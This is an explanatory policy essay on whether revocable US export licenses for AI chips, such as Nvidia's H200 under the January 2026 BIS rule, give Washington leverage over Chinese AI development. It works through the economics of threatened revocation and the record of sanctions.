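# Do Revocable Chip Export Licenses Change How Rival Countries Develop AI?

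## What a revocable chip license is and what it is meant to achieve

An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a buyer abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licenses for goods that have both civilian and military uses. Since October 7, 2022, those goods have included the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI) when the buyer is in China, under a rule that BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later revised. All BIS licenses are revocable, meaning the government can suspend, change or withdraw them before the exporter has delivered everything they cover.

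A revocable license is an option between banning the sale of AI chips to China and permitting it freely, because it lets Washington sell the chips while keeping the power to stop. It is hard to settle whether this changes how Chinese laboratories develop AI, partly because people who argue about these licenses want different things from them. Some want China to have fewer chips, some mainly want to gain time, and others hope to trade access for concessions or to keep Chinese engineers building on American hardware. If a Chinese cloud company bought 50,000 American chips under license, people who want Chinese engineers on American hardware would see the policy as working, while people who want China to have fewer chips would see it as failing. More data about those chips would not resolve the disagreement, because the two groups have different goals.

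### Why AI laboratories need these chips

The model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by running text through the model, measuring how wrong its predictions were, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this over trillions of words. Running the finished model takes less work per use, but millions of people may be using it. Both training and running the model consist of nearly all multiplication and addition, most of which can happen at the same time. An AI chip does many thousands of these operations at once, and a laboratory links thousands of chips for weeks or months to do a large training run.

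Weaker chips can do the same arithmetic as the best ones, but a laboratory that has only weaker chips needs more of them, along with more electricity and cabling, and it loses time moving data between chips. So restricting the best chips makes computing capacity (compute, for short) scarcer and more expensive, but does not make any particular model strictly impossible to build.

US rules measure a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance, or TPP. The basic operation is a multiply-accumulate: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Then

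TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bits per number).

The formula multiplies by 2 because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. It includes the bit length because chips can trade precision for speed, usually doing twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the center of the recent licenses, does roughly 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it does about 990 trillion, which gives the same TPP.

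TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from a chip's memory to its arithmetic units. Bandwidth often matters more than TPP for running a finished model, because the chip has to read through the model's weights to produce each word or piece of a word. A model with 100 billion one-byte weights takes up 100 gigabytes (GB). The H200 reads about 4,800 GB a second, so it can read that model's weights at most 48 times a second, however fast its arithmetic. Engineers can partly work around this limit, and one pass through the weights can serve many users. Because bandwidth can limit a chip's speed in this way, US rules now restrict it as well as TPP.

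### How BIS grants, limits and withdraws a license

An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describing the item, the parties and the use. *Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations, which governs applications, gives the Departments of Defense, Energy and State the right to review any of them. An agency that is referred an application has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and BIS treats a lack of response as no objection. Disagreements go up through three interagency bodies and can end with a decision by the president. The whole process is limited to 90 days, not counting time spent on such things as checking the buyer and negotiating conditions.

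How agencies handle an application depends heavily on the review standard. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses the license. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts. For advanced chips, these include the level of the technology, the customers, their compliance plans and contracts already in force, according to BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Agencies could still deny every application under case-by-case review.

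Under Part 750, a license for goods sets a maximum quantity and dollar value and normally lasts four years. BIS can attach conditions, which the exporter must pass on in writing to the parties they apply to. A buyer who has agreed to conditions generally stays bound by them after delivery, until the goods can be exported without a license. If the exporter made a false statement to get the license, the license is void from its date of issue.

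BIS can withdraw a license with much less procedure than it needs to refuse one. Before a refusal becomes final, BIS must tell the applicant the legal basis and allow 20 days for a response. Once the refusal is final, the applicant has 45 days to appeal. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke an existing license, in whole or in part, without notice. It can also stop a shipment at any stage, and order one already in transit to return or unload at a port of call. The provision does not authorize BIS to recover chips already running in a customer's data center.

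BIS can also revoke a license without a violation. Until 2011, the regulation tied revocation to cases where someone had broken the rules or was about to. BIS removed that condition in the Federal Register's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011), explaining that the government might want to stop a licensed export in which it later came to have an interest, "including a foreign policy interest". This matters for bargaining because a Chinese company can keep every promise it made and still lose its license over a quarrel between the two governments. The June 2026 text of the eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* still makes all licenses subject to revision, suspension or revocation.

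BIS can also require a license for sales that previously didn't need one. The same section on supercomputers and advanced chips lets it notify a single company that exporting a particular item to a particular customer now requires a license, because of an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in one of the uses the section covers. Lawyers call these "is informed" letters. BIS can give the notice orally, followed by a written version within two working days.

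Nvidia received such a notice in April 2025 for the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to stay under the American limits and had been selling to Chinese customers. On April 9, according to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025), the government told the company that the H20 now needed a license for China, citing the risk that it would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. In its results for that quarter, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments, nearly as much as the $4.6 billion of H20s it had sold in the same three months. BIS had not revoked a license, because the H20 had not needed one, but the practical effect on Nvidia and its customers was the same.

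### The rule of January 15, 2026

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export such chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second, and already be on sale in the United States. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau appears to have set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's next generation of chips, which includes the B200 with a TPP of about 36,000, remains under the presumption of denial.

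The opening also covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments from third countries and sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that these branches need a license wherever they are. As a result, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its own data center in Dubai.

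An applicant must supply nine certifications, or it falls back under the presumption of denial. Three of them mainly concern American buyers. The exporter must report how many of the chips it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity (production at the factories that make the chips) from American users. Exports of the chip to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received.

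Under the cap, China can receive up to half as many of a given chip as have been shipped to American customers, regardless of how much compute China already has. The count of American shipments runs from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If American customers had bought 800,000 H200s by then, 400,000 could go to China, so the limit rises with American demand for the chip. The cap also seems to apply to each product separately, which would give the MI325X its own allowance on top of the H200's. The rule's summary states the cap in units shipped and the binding text states it in aggregate TPP, but for a single chip model the two give the same number.

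The rule also requires an independent laboratory to certify, before export, that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and hold no financial stake in any party to the sale. It may test a sample that it picks from each batch. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for every exporter using that laboratory until the exporter finds another. This gives BIS a second way to restrict exports, in addition to its powers under Part 750.

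The remaining five deal with the customer:

- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and no barred party will get remote access to them.
- The exporter obtains the buyer's "Know Your Customer" procedures, the checks by which the buyer screens its own clients, and submits them to BIS.
- The exporter lists the intended remote users (those who will rent the chips over a network) located in, or belonging to companies from, China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries.
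- A buyer that rents out computing capacity will not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS, or give barred parties access to algorithms trained on them.
- The exporter describes the physical security of the site.

The license terms on remote users set requirements by agreement that the regulations did not yet impose on everyone. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities (2026)*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it narrowed that position only in November 2026, with a new rule.

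In February 2026 the US government granted Nvidia a license of this type to ship small amounts of H200s to specific Chinese customers after inspection in the United States. By November, BIS had approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). But *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping by then.

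### Four goals and how to tell whether a license meets them

**Denial** means keeping chips from the target so that it can do less, whether or not it changes any policy. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the compute Chinese companies can get for frontier AI. Denial was also the main concern in Congress when the January rule came out. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, predicting that with free sales of Nvidia's chips "the CCP would likely overtake us in the AI arms race".

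Denial has worked if Chinese laboratories have less total compute than they would have had otherwise, and train or run less capable models as a result. Counting refused licenses doesn't measure this, because laboratories can also rent chips abroad, smuggle them or buy Chinese ones. The answer also depends on which policy the license is compared with. A capped license lets fewer chips into China than free sale would, but more than the presumption of denial it replaced. Someone who wants only denial therefore has little reason to like the January rule, except that BIS can shut it off.

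**Delay** is a more modest aim, measured in months. China still reaches the same capabilities, but later. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Winning the AI Arms* (2026), Mast answered the usual objection that a few months hardly matter. AI helps to improve AI, he argued, so in this race "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". If he is right, a short early delay could grow into a long one, unless rivals can copy most of what the leader finds out. If the controls caused a delay, the time between an American laboratory reaching some level of capability and a Chinese one doing so would be longer than it would have been without them. A gap alone is weak evidence of this, because the Americans might have led anyway.

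The license may instead be meant to create **dependence**. In this case the sender wants Chinese laboratories to keep buying American chips and writing software for them, so that Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers. Jeffrey Kessler, under secretary of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), came close to stating this goal when he said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The policy would succeed if Chinese laboratories with a real choice kept choosing American hardware, and if Chinese chips won a smaller share of the market than they would have under a ban. Large sales alone would not be enough. BIS can revoke the license without notice, which is useful to a sender that wants control but gives the buyer a reason not to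 rely on the license. A laboratory may therefore buy every H200 it can get while moving its engineers to a domestic chip.

**Bargaining** means obtaining a concession by threatening to withdraw access or offering to restore it. In January 2026 the committee voted 42 to 2, as Roll Call (2026) reported, to advance Mast's bill requiring licenses for certain chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. According to ArcaMax, he shared a post complaining that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China" and added one word, "Correct." This is a bargaining argument of a loose sort: the president should have the chips to play with. The words Sacks endorsed name no concession that the president was to get in return, and without one it is hard to say what winning would look like. The test has to be an identifiable change in what the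 Chinese government or a Chinese company does, one that followed the threat or the offer and would not have happened without it. The concession need not concern AI at all. It could be about tariffs. (Trump also announced that 25% would be paid to the United States. That is revenue, and a Treasury receipt is no sign that a laboratory has changed course.)

These goals can conflict. If BIS revoked every license tomorrow, that would serve the goal of denial, at least for a while, but it would also end the dependence policy and remove the threat BIS was bargaining with. Governments usually pursue a mixture of these goals, so a result that looks like success for one may be a setback for another.

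Bargaining is also the goal that bears most directly on how a rival develops AI, as opposed to how much or how soon. None of the January rule's nine certifications requires a Chinese laboratory to test a model for dangerous abilities, limit the size of a training run, or accept any safety standard. The term on model weights comes closest, but it restricts only who may receive a finished model, not how the laboratory trains it. The conditions protect American supply and try to keep the chips away from the Chinese military, so a civilian laboratory could meet all nine without changing the model it planned to build.

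## Working out how much pressure a threat to revoke can exert

A threat to revoke a license changes what a buyer does only if losing the license would hurt the buyer more than giving in. The pressure therefore depends on what the buyer stands to lose, and we can add up those losses at least roughly.

### What the buyer would lose

Revoking a license stops only future deliveries, so the buyer keeps its installed chips and any models it has trained on them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of the release of open-weight AI (models whose weights anyone can download), notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. The buyer loses only the undelivered chips, and that loss lasts until it can get something as good elsewhere.

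Missing deliveries pile up. A buyer that expects 10,000 chips every quarter is 10,000 short in the first quarter after revocation, 20,000 short in the second and 30,000 short in the third. If a substitute arrives after n missed deliveries, then

loss = a × d × (1 + 2 + … + n)

Here d is the number of chips in each quarterly delivery, and a is how much more profit the buyer makes per quarter from one licensed chip than from the best alternative. The value of a can be small even if the American chip is much faster, because the buyer can instead use a slower Chinese chip, a chip rented abroad or a smuggled one.

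This example uses invented numbers. A Chinese cloud company has a four-year license for 10,000 chips a quarter, and a is $2,000. A Chinese chipmaker will offer an equally good chip, in any quantity, either one year or three years after the license begins. Washington revokes the license after either the second delivery or the tenth.

| Washington revokes after | Substitute after one year | Substitute after three years |
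|---|---|---|
| 2 deliveries | $60 million | $1,100 million |
| 10 deliveries | nothing | $60 million |

In the top right cell, the company misses ten deliveries before the substitute arrives, so it loses (1 + 2 + ... + 10) × 10,000 × $2,000, or $1.1 billion. Revoking the same license eight deliveries later would cost the company about an eighteenth as much. Real substitutes arrive gradually, which would make all these losses larger. But a company that expected trouble could ask for its deliveries early, leaving less to revoke.

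Revocation costs the company more if it rents the chips, because a renter has no installed stock. Suppose it rents 10,000 more chips each quarter from an American cloud provider. If access were revoked after the tenth quarter, with the substitute due at the end of the third year, the company would lose $460 million, compared with $60 million if it owned the chips. *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), a Just Security article by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses this logic to recommend that the United States rent out computing power or sell access to models if it wants lasting leverage.

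### When the buyer gives in

The buyer may doubt that Washington will carry out its threat. If p is the chance of revocation when the buyer refuses, and C is what the concession would cost the buyer, the buyer gives in when

p × loss > C

If p is 50% and the concession costs $200 million, the buyer gives in only in the top right cell, where the threat is worth $550 million. In the other three cells, the threat is worth $30 million or nothing.

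Economists have reasoned along these lines since Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbors. Hirschman argued that trade gives a country influence over its partner because the country can stop trading. The influence grows with how much the partner gains from the trade and with how long and painful it would be to find a replacement. In the formula, a × d corresponds roughly to the gain, and n to the length of the search. So a buyer can't gain a lot from American chips without being exposed to their loss.

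Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, put the same idea into a modern model. A dominant country's power is the gap between how well off the target is if it accepts the demands and keeps access, and how well off it is if it refuses and loses access. They find that this power rises very steeply as the dominant country gets close to controlling the whole supply. A country that controls 95% of an input has much more power than one that controls 85%, because the extra 10% available elsewhere can be enough for a medium-sized country to get by on. Fairly modest alternative supplies of chips could therefore weaken Washington's leverage. But China is not medium-sized, and it would need a much larger alternative supply before it could ignore a threat.

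A separate difficulty is that BIS licenses chips for companies, but only Beijing can make many of the concessions Washington might want, such as on tariffs. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, compare pressure on firms with pressure on their government. Their example is an American threat meant to make a small European country drop Huawei's equipment. Each firm that drops the equipment makes it a little less attractive to the others, since fewer firms share the costs of supporting it. No single firm takes this into account, so firms are easier to pressure than their government would be. The advantage of pressuring the government is that a threat against one sector can win a change in another. If ten Chinese companies held the example license, early revocation could cost them $11 billion in total, and Beijing could weigh that loss against a concession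 that none of the companies could make.

The comparison assumes that a government stands by while the hegemon pressures that country's firms, but China's government intervenes. Rhodium Group's research note *Back to the Future* (2025) reports that Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically bar installations of Nvidia's H20. Beijing can care about the Chinese chip industry even if each Chinese cloud company, left alone, would buy from Nvidia.

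The formula also implies that a buyer who would rather concede than lose the license should concede as soon as it believes the threat. Most successes should therefore happen before any license is revoked, so evidence from revocations alone would miss them. Drezner (2003) makes this argument about sanctions in general in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*.

### Why rivals concede less

So far C has been the direct loss from one concession, but between rivals it is larger. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) starts by comparing Iraq with Israel, which faced much less economic damage and conceded much more. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, international sanctions cost it about half its pre-war national product, but it still refused to give up any Kuwaiti territory, and a coalition took Kuwait back by force. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel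 to stop the building of new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli government refused and lost the next election, and its successor agreed to a freeze.

Drezner argues that the two targets responded differently because they expected different numbers of future disputes with the sender. A country that expects many more worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next one, both by giving the sender something useful and by showing that it yields to pressure. An ally expects few such disputes and can look mainly at the immediate losses. Expecting more disputes also makes the sender keener to threaten rivals, so governments threaten most readily where threats gain them least, which is the paradox in Drezner's title.

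Suppose the Chinese side in the example thinks that giving in once will bring three more demands of the same size. Giving in would then cost it $800 million, so a threat worth $550 million would fail.

Drezner predicts that rivals make moderate concessions when a standoff would hurt them much more than the country threatening them, and minor ones when the gap is small. So the harm to the United States also matters. It would lose Nvidia's sales and face any Chinese retaliation. In 2025, according to Rhodium Group, China restricted export licenses for rare-earth materials and magnets, threatening production lines around the world. If China can answer a chip cutoff this way, the gap in harm is smaller than it would seem from the number of chips China would lose.

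Iraq and Israel also differ in ways that have little to do with expected conflict. Israeli voters, unlike Iraqis, could replace the government that refused, for example. The comparison illustrates Drezner's theory but does little to test it. He tests it with statistical analysis and a long study of Russia's pressure on the other former Soviet states. I would trust the direction of the effect more than any estimate of its size, and the direction is bad for anyone hoping to extract large concessions from China.

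### What a promise not to revoke is worth

Complying with a threat to revoke a license makes sense only if it keeps the license in place. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) builds on Thomas Schelling's point that "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if the other side believes "And if you stop I won't". The paper argues that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a state that can easily carry out a threat can also easily come back with another demand. A record of leaving others alone once they have complied can make up for this.

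They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatens provocations against American forces if it refuses. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States had it. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had later pressed for more. A stronger China made the threats more believable and the assurances less so, while a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both. They were members of the public imagining a military crisis, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a ministry or a cloud company would weigh a chip license, though the underlying logic easily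 applies there too.

Let q be the chance that Washington revokes the license even though the buyer complied. The buyer then gives in when

(p − q) × loss > C

When the threat comes early, a substitute is three years away and p is 50%, the threat is worth $440 million if q is 10%, more than enough to secure a concession costing $200 million. If q is 40%, the threat is worth $110 million and the buyer refuses, although it faces the same loss and believes the threat just as firmly.

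BIS's power to revoke a license without a violation, and its treatment of the H20 in April 2025, give a Chinese buyer good reason to think that q is high. Rhodium Group's distinction between "foundational" controls, meant to contain China's chip and AI industries, and "transactional" ones, meant for bargaining, suggests another reason. An official who wants containment will want to revoke the license whatever the buyer does. If Beijing can't tell which kind of control it faces, or thinks the next administration will change the answer, it has little reason to make concessions in return for a promise.

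Steps that make a threat more believable tend to make it harder to believe that the target will be spared if it complies. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma and traces it through attempts to stop nuclear programs in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. BIS's power to revoke licenses without notice is a clear case, because it convinces a buyer that the cutoff could come tomorrow even if the buyer has done everything asked of it.

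### How a credible threat wears out its own leverage

A buyer that fears revocation can prepare for it. Suppose the company in the example can spend $300 million at the start of the license to help a Chinese chipmaker finish its chip in one year rather than three. This cuts the cost of an early revocation from $1,100 million to $60 million, a saving of $1,040 million. If the company puts the chance of revocation at 10%, the investment saves $104 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't invest. At 50%, the average saving is $520 million and the investment is worth making. The break-even chance is about 29%.

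Once the company has invested, the value of the threat falls from $550 million to $30 million. Washington lost nearly all of its leverage by making its threat more credible.

The company could instead concede. If it trusted Washington to stop after one concession costing $200 million, it would do so rather than spend $300 million on chips. If it expected a second demand next year, the two concessions would cost $400 million, and buying the chips would be cheaper. Drezner's point about rivals and the problem of assurances applies here, because a buyer that expects more demands, or doesn't trust Washington's promise to stop, has a stronger reason to invest. The option to invest also limits what Washington can extract over the life of the license to not much more than it would cost the buyer to become independent, provided the buyer has time to do so.

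In the 1970s, Arad and Hillman's *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage* analyzed embargo threats for goods that become cheaper to make as a country gains experience making them. If chips are such goods, making the first expensive ones at home also gives a country experience that lowers the cost of later ones. Hirschman's *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), which revisited his own earlier book, argued that a dependent country tends to give the relationship far more attention than the dominant one does, and so is more likely to work at escaping it.

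Clayton and colleagues' model of fragmentation produces an extreme version of this result. Each country expects pressure, so it subsidizes its own alternative and restricts the dominant country's product until it is completely cut off, and every country ends up worse off than if nobody had used coercion. The dominant country can do better by committing in advance to use less of its power, because other countries then stay in its network. The basic model covers payment systems and assumes identical countries, and the complete separation results from that simple setup. The advice about self-restraint seems to depend less on those assumptions. For chips, it suggests that Washington might have more leverage with a license it could revoke only for listed reasons than with one it can revoke at will.

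Time can help the seller as well as the buyer. *Why do sanctions need time to work?* (van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk, 1995) models a target that learns how serious the sender is, which makes it more inclined to comply, while adjusting its economy, which makes it less so. In the model, sanctions that fail at first can still work later if the learning outweighs the adjustment, and the target will certainly comply in the end if the damage it can never adjust away exceeds what it gains by holding out. If Chinese factories can eventually match whatever Washington would license, that permanent damage is close to zero for China, and Washington has to get its concession early.

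*Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2013) provides some evidence of the same fading. It estimated that a boycott of Iranian oil would push Iran toward a more democratic system, but that this effect would be significant only in the first two years and would reverse after six or seven, as the economy adjusted. The timing may differ for chips, since China buys them, whereas Iran sells oil.

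### Selling to keep China dependent

The case for selling chips is that it delays the development of a substitute. Albergotti (2025), in *The biggest fear in the AI race*, reported that White House officials believe Chinese firms that can buy powerful Nvidia chips will build on Nvidia's software, CUDA, and put less effort into their own. The officials planned ongoing licenses that would keep approved buyers about 18 months behind the best American chips. Rhodium Group quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as wanting to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". Nvidia says export controls have mostly helped its foreign competitors.

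In the formula, sales increase n. Ongoing licenses also keep leverage from running out as deliveries arrive, since there is always another generation of chips still to come. This reasoning is sound, and it is the strongest reason to think that licensed sales could produce more leverage than a ban.

Making a buyer dependent on American chips requires the buyer's cooperation. A Chinese company can buy every American chip on offer while also funding a domestic alternative, and when American officials talk publicly about addiction, they give Beijing a reason to insist that companies do so. White House officials took signals that the Communist Party might limit H200 imports as evidence that it feared becoming dependent. That is a reasonable reading, but Beijing could also prevent the dependence by limiting imports.

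The CNAS researchers' article compares chips to generators. A power company can raise its prices or cut off a customer, whereas the maker of a generator has no control over it after the sale. The article also points out that American laboratories have moved away from Nvidia. Anthropic now does most of its computing on other companies' chips, and Google trains its Gemini models on its own. These laboratories switched without any political reason to, so Chinese laboratories, which have strong political reasons, can probably switch too. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, still trained on American chips when the article appeared but was adapting its models to run on Chinese ones.

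These examples are good evidence that software doesn't lock a laboratory in forever, but weaker evidence that China can do without American chips, because Anthropic and Google had excellent alternatives available in large quantities. A Chinese laboratory that rewrote all its software would still need somebody to make the chips.

How much pressure a threat to revoke can exert depends heavily on what is holding Chinese chipmakers back. Rhodium Group reports estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip production ranging from 200,000 to 700,000 or more, while Nvidia had already shipped more than 3.6 million of its newest chips by July. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, letting Nvidia into China takes no customers away from it. In that case, factories and the controls on chipmaking equipment determine when China will have a substitute for Nvidia's chips, and selling H200s adds to China's compute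 without delaying that substitute. If Huawei's main problem is instead that too few developers use its chips and find the faults in its software, Nvidia's sales to Huawei's customers do slow Huawei down. Both constraints probably apply to some degree, but the dependence argument holds only if the second matters a great deal.

### Denying the chips, or moving the limit

The CNAS researchers conclude that China's total computing power is what ultimately matters. A government that accepts this can withhold the chips without bargaining. Under a ban, Washington has no licenses left to threaten to revoke, but it can still offer to lift the ban, and that offer is worth as much to the buyer as the avoided loss in the formula. A ban also gives China the strongest possible reason to invest in substitutes, since the cutoff has already happened. People who favor a ban therefore have to believe that the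 extra investment won't make substitutes arrive much sooner, which again depends on factories and equipment.

Rhodium Group describes the Biden administration's policy as "freeze-in-place", with a fixed limit on what China could buy while American chips improved. Under the alternative, a "sliding scale", the limit rises as Chinese chips improve, so the American chip on sale is always somewhat better than the local one. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Albergotti quotes, points out that the United States managed technology exports this way for decades. A sliding scale keeps a above zero, so the license never becomes worthless.

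Rhodium Group objects that a sliding scale rewards China for making better chips, because each improvement also forces Washington to allow exports of better American chips. In the example, if the $300 million investment also unlocked American chips worth an extra $100 million to the company, it would be worth making once the chance of revocation reached 19%, instead of 29%.

This objection applies to a limit that follows Chinese progress. The 18-month lag that White House officials described follows American progress, so China would not raise the limit by improving its own chips. But Washington would have to allow exports of better chips every year, even if Huawei made no progress. The January 2026 rule instead fixes the limit at a TPP of 21,000, so unless BIS revises it, the leverage will shrink as Chinese chips approach that figure.

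Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that any of these policies can rely on chips for long. It argues that smuggling is widespread, that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, and that countries benefit from AI by spreading it through their economies as well as by building the best model. Despite its title, the article contains little about bargaining, so applying its points to threats to revoke licenses requires some inference.

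Smuggling clearly weakens a threat to revoke, because it gives the buyer another source of chips. It is less clear that better algorithms do. They let a laboratory do more with each chip, which may reduce the number it needs or make each additional chip more useful, and a rival with more chips can usually use the same algorithms. Spreading AI through the economy seems to strengthen the threat instead. Serving a model to millions of people takes a great deal of computing, and Rhodium Group regards this as the more pressing bottleneck for China. If so, a threat to withhold chips that run models well would put more pressure on Beijing as Chinese companies put AI to wider use, until Chinese factories could supply those chips themselves.

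## Finding how often sanctions and smart sanctions work

A formula can show when a buyer should give in to a threat, but we need past cases to learn how often governments and companies actually do. Researchers have been counting such cases since the 1980s. One well-known count puts the success rate of sanctions at about a third, while another, covering largely the same sanctions, puts it at about one in twenty. The two sides agree on many of the facts but disagree about what counts as a sanction and how much credit sanctions deserve when the military was also involved. Both disagreements affect which rate fits a chip license.

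### Scoring two hundred cases

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases of sanctions for foreign-policy purposes that began between 1914 and 2000. It splits them into 204 observations because some cases had more than one target or goal, or went through separate phases. The book is the third edition of a study first published in the 1980s, and many later studies either use its data or criticize it.

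They give each observation two marks from 1 to 4. One is for the result, from a failure (1) to a sender that got all or nearly all of what it wanted (4). The other is for how much the sanctions contributed, from making things worse (1) to being decisive (4). They multiply the marks and call a product of 9 or more a success, which requires at least a 3 on both. A sender that got everything it wanted, with sanctions playing only a minor part, scores 4 × 2 = 8 and counts as a failure.

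Hufbauer and colleagues assigned the marks by judgment, relying heavily on what earlier scholars had written about each case. They counted sanctions as a success if the sender got at least part of what it wanted and the sanctions helped substantially, possibly alongside a war. By this fairly modest standard, 70 of the 204 observations (34%) succeeded.

The success rate varies with the sender's goal and with how the two sides got along beforehand. In the table, an antagonistic target is one that was in an opposing camp before the episode began, as the Soviet Union was for the United States.

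| The sender's goal | Successes | Success rate | Rate against antagonistic targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 22 of 43 | 51% | 13% |
| A change of regime | 25 of 80 | 31% | 15% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 of 19 | 21% | 0% |
| Weakening military potential | 9 of 29 | 31% | 40% |
| Another major change of policy | 10 of 33 | 30% | 0% |
| All goals | 70 of 204 | 34% | 19% |

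Sanctions with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, worked about half the time. Only eight of these 43 observations involved an antagonist, and the only success among those eight came in 1933, when British pressure on the Soviet Union won the release of six British subjects whom Moscow had accused of spying. Across all goals, sanctions worked 46% of the time against friends, 33% against neutral countries and 19% against antagonists. One would expect this order if rivals worry that a concession will invite further demands.

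The 40% success rate for weakening an antagonist's military potential is less encouraging for chip controls than it looks, though keeping chips from the Chinese military is one of their stated purposes. The book's case tables list nine successes in this category. Three come from the two world wars, and the others include Britain's war with Argentina over the Falklands and the long campaign against Iraq. In seven of the nine, the sender also used military force, covert action or a show of force. The other two were American efforts in the mid-1970s to stop two allies, South Korea and Taiwan, from acquiring the means to reprocess nuclear fuel.

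That leaves three observations in which the sender tried to weaken an antagonist by economic means alone: the Western Cold War embargoes on the Soviet bloc (score 6) and on China (2), and American measures against the Soviet Union in 1981 over the crisis in Poland (1). In the 1990 edition, the category had only 2 successes in 10, because the nuclear cases then counted as modest goals.

### What went with success

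Sanctions that combined controls on exports, imports and finance succeeded 40% of the time. Financial sanctions alone, which usually meant withholding aid, succeeded 36% of the time, and trade controls alone succeeded 25%. A chip license is a narrow trade control, so it is closest to the last group.

Leaving out Iraq, an extreme case, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national product a year, compared with 1.6% for failures. Losing American chips would cost China far less than either. If China lost all of the 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by November 2026, and each was worth $30,000 to its buyer, the loss would be about $26 billion, or roughly 0.14% of an economy of some $19 trillion. National product may be a poor measure here, because Beijing could value a place at the frontier of AI at much more than the price of the chips. Anyone who expects large concessions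 has to rely on that strategic value, since the ordinary economic damage is small.

Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, and failed ones lasted 8.4. Hufbauer and colleagues take this as a reason to impose the strongest measures at once instead of tightening them gradually, because a target uses the extra time to find other suppliers. The averages support this advice less than they seem to. A sender usually lifts sanctions when the target complies and keeps them when it doesn't, so failures would last longer even if time made no difference. Hufbauer and colleagues accept that duration and outcome affect each other. Their advice does fit the example of the invented cloud company, where leverage shrank as deliveries arrived.

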